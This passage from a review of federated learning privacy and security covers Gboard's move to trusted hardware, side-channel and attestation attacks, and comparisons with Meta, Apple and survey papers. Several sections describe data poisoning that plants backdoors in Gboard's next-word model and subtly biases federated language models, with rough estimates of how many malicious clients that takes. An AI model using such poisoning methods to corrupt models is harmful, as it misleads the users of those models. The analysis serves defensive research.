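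In return, users must trust that the hardware works and that its manufacturer does not collude with Google. Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks, processor flaws and side channels from the first version's guarantees. A side channel is an indirect sign of what a program is doing, such as its timing or memory use.

*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) studies side channels on AMD's trusted hardware, one of the two types that Google uses. A computer divides its memory into blocks called pages, typically of 4 kilobytes. Whoever controls the host machine can block access to a page and see when the protected program tries to use it. This reveals which page the program needed, but not what the page contains. AMD, Intel and Arm all exclude this leak from what they say their hardware prevents.

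Zhang and colleagues found that a program Google had deployed for counting frequent items leaked private information through side channels. In another test, code running next to the protected data leaked it at 497 kilobits per second. That attack requires the attacker to supply some of the code, which is relevant to Gboard because Google can load confidential routines there. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that side channels limit the guarantee for such routines.

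Even the length of an encrypted message can reveal information about a user's data. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a program that counts which apps people use on which phones. The attacker submits fake entries for five Android apps, including Reddit, and then lets in one real user's entry. In an early version of the software, the encrypted message containing the counts was 190 bytes long if the real entry was Reddit on Android and 217 bytes if it was Reddit on an iPhone. Google now adds padding of random length. The researchers also designed a fix for a similar leak through memory use, but they list four other side channels as unsolved, including message timing and memory access patterns.

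Neither study tested a program that trains a language model. Such a program looks up a row of its embedding table for each word, so its memory accesses could plausibly reveal which words a user typed. If each row took 512 bytes, a 4-kilobyte page would hold eight rows, and the operator could narrow each word to eight candidates. This is an inference from how the attacks work and has not been demonstrated on Gboard.

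Attestation can also fail. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation key on AMD's EPYC Milan server chips. Anyone with that key could make a machine falsely appear to run approved software. Switching to Intel would not avoid side channels. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines them on the Intel technology that Google also uses.

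A failure of the trusted hardware would probably do more damage than a failure of secure aggregation in the older system. The attacker could directly read training data from millions of phones at once until the keys expired, whereas a failure of secure aggregation would reveal updates from which the attacker would still have to reconstruct text.

Google has started to run a one-shot secure aggregation protocol inside trusted hardware for simpler tasks, so that no server ever decrypts an individual's contribution. Gascón and Raykova (2026), who describe the system in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, say they expect researchers to find new side channels. The system collects statistics about Android's safety features and does not train Gboard's models. Secure aggregation computes sums, whereas Gboard's new training program needs to read each user's examples.

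### What the change does to poisoning

In the new system, the published program computes every gradient, so phones do not send them. A malicious phone therefore cannot multiply its update by 100 or design one by hand, and the program can enforce the clipping limit without zero-knowledge proofs. These benefits follow from the design, but Daly and colleagues did not test the system against poisoning.

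Attestation proves what the server does with an upload, but it doesn't prove that anyone typed the text. A compromised phone could still upload false sentences that make the keyboard suggest an attacker's word. In the word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker using only false data needed 0.5% of the clients. The same share of the 17.8 million uploads for Gboard's Japanese model would be 89,000. This is only a rough guide, because the experiment used a different model and did not limit the length of updates. The new system may also help an attacker because it uses every upload collected before training starts, while the older system left out most available phones.

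Trusted hardware could ease the conflict between privacy and robustness. The training program can access every user's gradient while Google cannot, so it could compute a median or discard suspicious examples. Daly and colleagues describe no such filter. Adding one could require more privacy noise, and its code would appear in the public log, where attackers could study it. Bell-Clark and colleagues note that some uploads may be malicious and that differential privacy allows for this, but they are referring to the privacy of honest users' data, not the model's accuracy.

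Daly and colleagues report no poisoning attack on Gboard, but this is weak evidence that none took place. The older system hid individual updates from the people who would have looked for an attack, and a backdoor that affects a few phrases would hardly change average typing speed.

### Meta and Apple

Meta's system, Papaya, can train without cohorts. Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested it on nearly 100 million Android phones with a model that predicts the next word. When the server waited for all 1,000 phones in a round, the round lasted 21 times as long as the average phone needed. Google's first system avoided this delay by discarding the last phones to finish. Papaya can instead run asynchronously, replacing each phone as soon as it finishes or fails and updating the model after every 100 uploads, even if some phones trained on a slightly outdated version.

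The table compares the three methods after a million client updates. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Method | Perplexity, all clients | Perplexity, clients with the most data | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for every phone | 68.4 | 47.8 | 131 hours |
| Discard the slowest phones | 73.0 | 73.2 | 18.6 hours |
| Asynchronous | 57.3 | 38.5 | 18.3 hours |

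The slowest phones often had the most data, so discarding them made the model 53% worse for the people who typed the most. A dropout rate alone does not show this harm, because the harm depends on whose phones are missing. The asynchronous method also updated the model more often, which accounts for part of its lead.

Papaya's secure aggregation relies on trusted hardware, but gives it very little data. Each phone adds a mask to its update and sends the hardware only the 16-byte seed used to generate the mask. When enough updates have arrived, the hardware expands the seeds and gives the server the sum of the masks. Up to 10% of phones dropped out, but no other phone had to help repair the sum. If the hardware failed, Meta could unmask individual updates but would not have the text itself. In 2021, Papaya did not yet have differential privacy. Eichner and colleagues add that outsiders could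 not verify what it did.

Apple's system, which Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021) describe in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, also avoids assembling a cohort. Phones download a list of tasks, pick one at random and report back when they can. The server closes a task once it has enough results. Only devices whose owners have opted in take part, which may make the results less representative. Apple also checks that each device is genuine. This makes it harder for an attacker to create fake clients, but a genuine phone can still hold false data.

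Apple first built the system to tune a few settings for speech recognition. For this tuning, phones report only how well each setting worked, which reveals much less than a model update. When Apple trains neural networks, phones add noise to their updates before sending them. According to Eichner and colleagues, Apple has not published its phone or server code.

| System | What clients send | What hides one client's contribution | Who adds privacy noise |
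|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, older | Model updates | Secure aggregation | The server |
| Gboard, new | Encrypted training data | Trusted hardware | The program in trusted hardware |
| Papaya, 2021 | Masked updates | Masks and trusted hardware | Nobody |
| Apple, 2021 | Noisy updates | Noise and encryption | The phone |

### Farms and hospitals

Federations of institutions are much smaller, and privacy noise degrades their models more. Lei, Abid and colleagues ran two for several months (*Private Computation Space*, 2026). One trained a model on research farms in New York to outline plants in photographs, as a step towards measuring nitrogen in the soil. The other used data from ten Californian weather stations to predict how much water would evaporate from soil and plants.

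Lei and colleagues ran the clients on Raspberry Pis, which are small, inexpensive computers, and the system kept working when clients lost their connections. They rejected cryptographic secure aggregation because it needs several rounds of messages, which rural networks could not reliably carry. Instead, they combined the clients' updates in trusted hardware, which added less than 2% to the total training time.

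Differential privacy with an ε of about 10 reduced the overlap between predicted and true plant outlines from 0.85 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. For the weather stations, the share of variation the model explained fell from 0.88 to 0.84. Gboard can spread its noise over 6,500 contributions per round, but these federations had only a handful of clients. Their guarantee is also narrower, because it protects a single record, such as one photograph, rather than everything a farm contributes.

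Lei and colleagues assume that nobody poisons the model, because the participants use it themselves and would suffer from worse predictions. This assumption is reasonable for research farms and public weather stations, but less so for competing businesses. A bank might gain from a fraud detector that overlooks certain transactions, and an intruder in a hospital's network would not care how well the hospital's model worked.

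Encryption can require far more computation than trusted hardware. In *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem*, Zorz (2026) reports on doctoral research by Beyazıt Bestami Yüksel, who divided about 21,800 heart recordings among simulated hospitals. Computing on encrypted updates took about 30% more work when each hospital had different patients, and up to 1,200% more when the data was divided in more complicated ways. A live federation would probably have further overhead from messier data and networks.

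### What outsiders can check

The companies that run these systems wrote most of the accounts of them. Google's public log lets outsiders check which programs may read users' data, if someone reads those programs, but not how many phones took part or how fast people typed. Daly and colleagues tested only one configuration for each model, and the ρ of 0.215 is for the best of the new models in the live test. They describe the effect on typing as neutral without saying how small a difference the test could have detected.

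Google's researchers have also published weaknesses in the company's own systems, including the message-length attack, and Google employees helped write *SNPeek*. An independent audit by the security firm NCC Group (2025) found that attackers could use timing to unmask users of Private AI Compute, a separate Google service that runs large AI models in protected hardware. Google called the risk theoretical and said traffic from many users makes it hard to link a query to a person.

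## What the surveys list as open problems

Companies work on the problems that arise in their own products. Surveys cover a wider field, since they draw on dozens or hundreds of papers and list what remains unsolved. But none of the four recent surveys discussed here reran the experiments it describes.

### How the surveys chose their papers

The baseline is *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by Kairouz and colleagues that grew out of a 2019 workshop and was finalized in 2021. They discussed the problems they considered important and did not select papers by a formal procedure. Two of the four later surveys follow PRISMA, guidelines for documenting how reviewers search for papers and why they exclude them.

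*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (August 2025) reviews 217 papers, selected from 2,002 that were screened after 59 search queries. Each had to have an "impact score" above 5, which favours prominent work but not necessarily work that others have reproduced. The paper states that only one of 16 surveys covers both privacy and security, but its own table credits at least four earlier surveys with full coverage of attacks and defences in both areas.

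*A Survey of Federated Learning* (Mahmud, Mahmud and Rahman, 2026) started from 9,812 records published between January 2023 and October 2025. Removing duplicates left 5,085. Two reviewers screened these and kept 98 studies, 84 from journals and 14 from conferences.

For *Securing federated learning*, Krishna and Anusha (2026) narrowed about 400 records to 15 studies. They report removing all conference papers, although their stated criteria allow papers from major conferences. Most of the 15 studies use federated learning to detect intruders in other networks, such as those of household devices or drones, so they provide little evidence about attacks on federated learning itself.

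The preference for journals matters because researchers in cryptography and machine learning publish much of their best work at conferences, where RoFL, FLAME and the attack by Pasquini and colleagues all appeared.

*A Review of Research on Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) sorts protocols by technique: homomorphic encryption (which allows computation on encrypted data), secret sharing, differential privacy and blockchains. Its introduction does not explain how the authors chose the protocols.

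### What a survey can show

Researchers have paid more attention to privacy protection than to jamming, in which an attacker disrupts the radio signals between clients and the server. Of the 5,085 papers Mahmud and colleagues screened, they assigned 1,050 to privacy protection, 725 to personalised models, 600 to differences between clients and 170 to jamming.

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* compares 13 software frameworks. According to its table, only FedML has a complete set of simulated attacks, but it lacks secure aggregation. Flower and PaddleFL have secure aggregation but no simulated attacks. Anyone who wanted to study poisoning under secure aggregation would therefore have had to build part of the system themselves.

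A survey that only collects other people's results cannot show which defence works best. The same survey reports that when 20% of clients attacked, the robust rule Bulyan kept accuracy as high as 85%, compared with 78% for the trimmed mean and 75% for Krum. It then recommends FLAME and FLTrust for backdoors or heterogeneous data. These rankings apply only to the attacks in the original experiments. RING and the attack in *XFED* later defeated FLAME.

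### Privacy, robustness and unusual clients

The central conflict is that encryption hides the updates that robust rules need to inspect. Mahmud and colleagues state this most strongly, writing that encryption makes such rules impossible to use. This goes too far, because they also describe several systems that run these rules on hidden updates, usually by dividing the work between servers. One of these, SPEFL, uses three servers and ran 141 times faster than methods based on homomorphic encryption, but its designers tested it only on clients with similar data.

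*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* proposes robust rules that can still detect anomalies under privacy noise. It also suggests encrypting only the most sensitive layers of a model, so that the server can inspect the rest. Protocols such as Armadillo have narrowed the problem because they can enforce length limits on hidden updates, but short updates can still be harmful.

The survey also argues that poisoning can make privacy attacks more effective. It gives no experiment, but Mahmud and colleagues describe one from 2023 on a related attack, in which Wang and co-workers had a malicious client train on false labels to make the model more sensitive to an unrelated property of other clients' data. The client could then detect this property, often scoring above 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without poisoning, the same kind of attack did no better than guessing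 once the model had finished learning. A defence against poisoning can therefore also protect privacy, but researchers miss this benefit if they test poisoning and privacy separately.

Both surveys also list the difficulty of telling attackers from honest clients with unusual data. The 2025 survey contradicts itself about whether the median and trimmed mean help. It states that they often become less effective when clients' data differs, but elsewhere recommends them for such data because they remove the influence of clients that differ from the rest. The experiments described earlier mostly support the first statement.

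Mahmud and colleagues report a more encouraging result with an intrusion detector that trains partly personalised models. In a test with 20 clients, 30% of them malicious, it stayed more than 95% accurate, while the median and MultiKrum failed. Allouah and colleagues proved that differences between honest clients' data leave an error that no algorithm can remove, so such methods can reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

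### Servers, costs and many rounds

On malicious servers, the surveys focus mainly on how to check results. *A Review of Research on Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* recommends that clients verify the combined model, for example with secret sharing that exposes false shares. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* calls for more efficient proofs that the server added the updates correctly. Neither measure would stop a server that sends different models to different clients, because the sum it returns can still be correct. Google's new system reduces this problem by letting phones check the server's program before they upload anything, but users have to trust the hardware.

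Every survey lists the overhead of cryptography as an open problem. The review of secure aggregation notes that this overhead can also reduce accuracy, because slow clients may not finish training in time. It cites a scheme with verifiable results in which each of 500 users had to send 70 megabytes per update. The 2025 survey recommends testing how protocols handle many dropouts and suggests using blockchains that leave most of the work to ordinary servers. Its recommendations do not include one-shot protocols, although two of them, OPA and Willow, had appeared the year before. Researchers have made more progress on reducing overhead than on most of the other problems, though proving that hidden updates stay within a limit still takes much longer than adding them up.

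The surveys treat privacy loss over many rounds less precisely. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* suggests giving clients different privacy budgets depending on how much their data differs from other clients' data. Mahmud and colleagues suggest adjusting the protection to the measured risk of a leak. With both ideas, if the amount of noise depends on private data, that amount can itself reveal something about the data. A formal guarantee would have to include this loss, but the surveys do not address it. For Gboard, Google has narrowed the problem of privacy loss over many rounds without such adjustments, by using correlated noise and scheduling users' data better.

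### Tests, benchmarks and language models

Mahmud and colleagues point out that the designers of several defences against gradient inversion did not test them against attackers who know how the defence works. They also describe a poisoning attack that is trained against simulated defences and can then defeat defences it was not trained on. It reduced accuracy to about 10% under several robust aggregation rules, but was much weaker when 15% or fewer of the clients were malicious. RING has since shown that some defences fail even against attackers who do not know which one the server uses.

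Three of the surveys call for common benchmarks. Krishna and Anusha criticise the lack of large-scale tests under realistic conditions, and they report no more than 100 clients for any of the 15 studies. Mahmud and colleagues want benchmarks to include differences between clients, changing cohorts and the combined effect of many rounds. The 2025 survey adds attacks that combine poisoning with privacy leaks to this list. Recent experiments still largely lack common benchmarks, since researchers choose their own datasets, proportions of attackers and measures of success.

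The 2025 survey also warns that large language models trained with federated learning memorise data, which secure aggregation does not prevent, and that an attacker could subtly bias their output. Such a bias is harder to detect than a wrong label because there may be no single correct answer. The survey proposes methods for fine-tuning models on private instructions and for removing a client's data from a trained model. Later experiments have measured part of the privacy risk, including the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues on models with up to six billion parameters. Practical defences for models of this size remain an open problem.

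### Claims that need conditions

The surveys disagree about whether researchers have solved poisoning. *A Review of Research on Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* states that robust solutions exist and cites two blockchain systems. But it also reports that one of them reaches at most 80% accuracy under heavy poisoning and that their consensus method suits only small groups. The review warns that blockchain systems leave clients' models unencrypted unless their designers add further protection. Without that protection, these systems do not solve the problem of combining robustness with privacy.

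Some claims confuse protecting privacy with protecting against poisoning. In its discussion of intrusion detection, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* lists secure multi-party computation, which includes secure aggregation, as a guard against poisoning. It later warns that secure aggregation and heavy privacy noise can make attackers harder to detect, and the experiments described earlier support this warning. The survey also classifies FLTrust as a privacy defence, although FLTrust requires the server to inspect every client's update.

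The survey also describes "SoK" as a defence designed to prevent the reconstruction of data, but the cited work is a review of secure aggregation protocols. SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for such reviews.

The surveys also differ on how much differential privacy reduces accuracy. The review of secure aggregation gives a typical loss of 1% to 2% for Gaussian noise, without stating ε, the clipping limit or the number of clients. Mahmud and colleagues cite experiments by Hu and co-workers in which local noise reduced an image model's accuracy by more than 41%. Both figures may be correct for the systems they describe, but neither is useful as a general estimate.

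In the same experiments, Hu and co-workers recovered images from updates in a system with central differential privacy by estimating the clipping limit. This shows that clipping alone does not protect clients from the server. Mahmud and colleagues also take it as evidence that differential privacy is fundamentally vulnerable to attackers who adapt. But the attack used updates without noise, so it does not break the guarantee of central differential privacy, which covers only the result after the server has added noise.

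### What changed after 2021

In 2021, Kairouz and colleagues listed the conflict between secure aggregation and defences against poisoning as an open problem. They wanted more efficient proofs that hidden updates stay within a limit, and asked which robust rules could run efficiently under secure aggregation. Researchers have since made the proofs much more efficient, but the second question remains open for most rules.

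Fairness also remained an open problem, but the emphasis changed. Kairouz and colleagues were concerned that a model would serve some people badly because their phones were rarely available for training. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* concentrates on attackers who deliberately bias a model against a group. Meta's results with slow phones show that the older concern is still relevant.

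The newer surveys add fine-tuning of large language models and give more space to blockchains, jamming and energy use. Mahmud and colleagues also treat timing as a basic design choice, because a server that waits for a whole cohort can run secure aggregation more easily than one that accepts updates as they arrive.

Accidental failures have become less prominent in the surveys. Kairouz and colleagues discussed faulty software and corrupted data separately from attacks. The 2025 survey lists dropouts and slow clients among attacks, though it acknowledges that most are not deliberate. A designer who treats every dropout as suspicious might penalise people with old phones or poor connections.

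Trusted hardware has also become less prominent in the surveys. In 2021, Kairouz and colleagues presented it as one of the main ways for clients to verify what a server does. *A Review of Research on Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* does not include it among its four privacy techniques, and the 2025 survey recommends it only for checking updates on clients' own devices. About a year later, Google announced that it had moved Gboard's training into trusted hardware on its servers.
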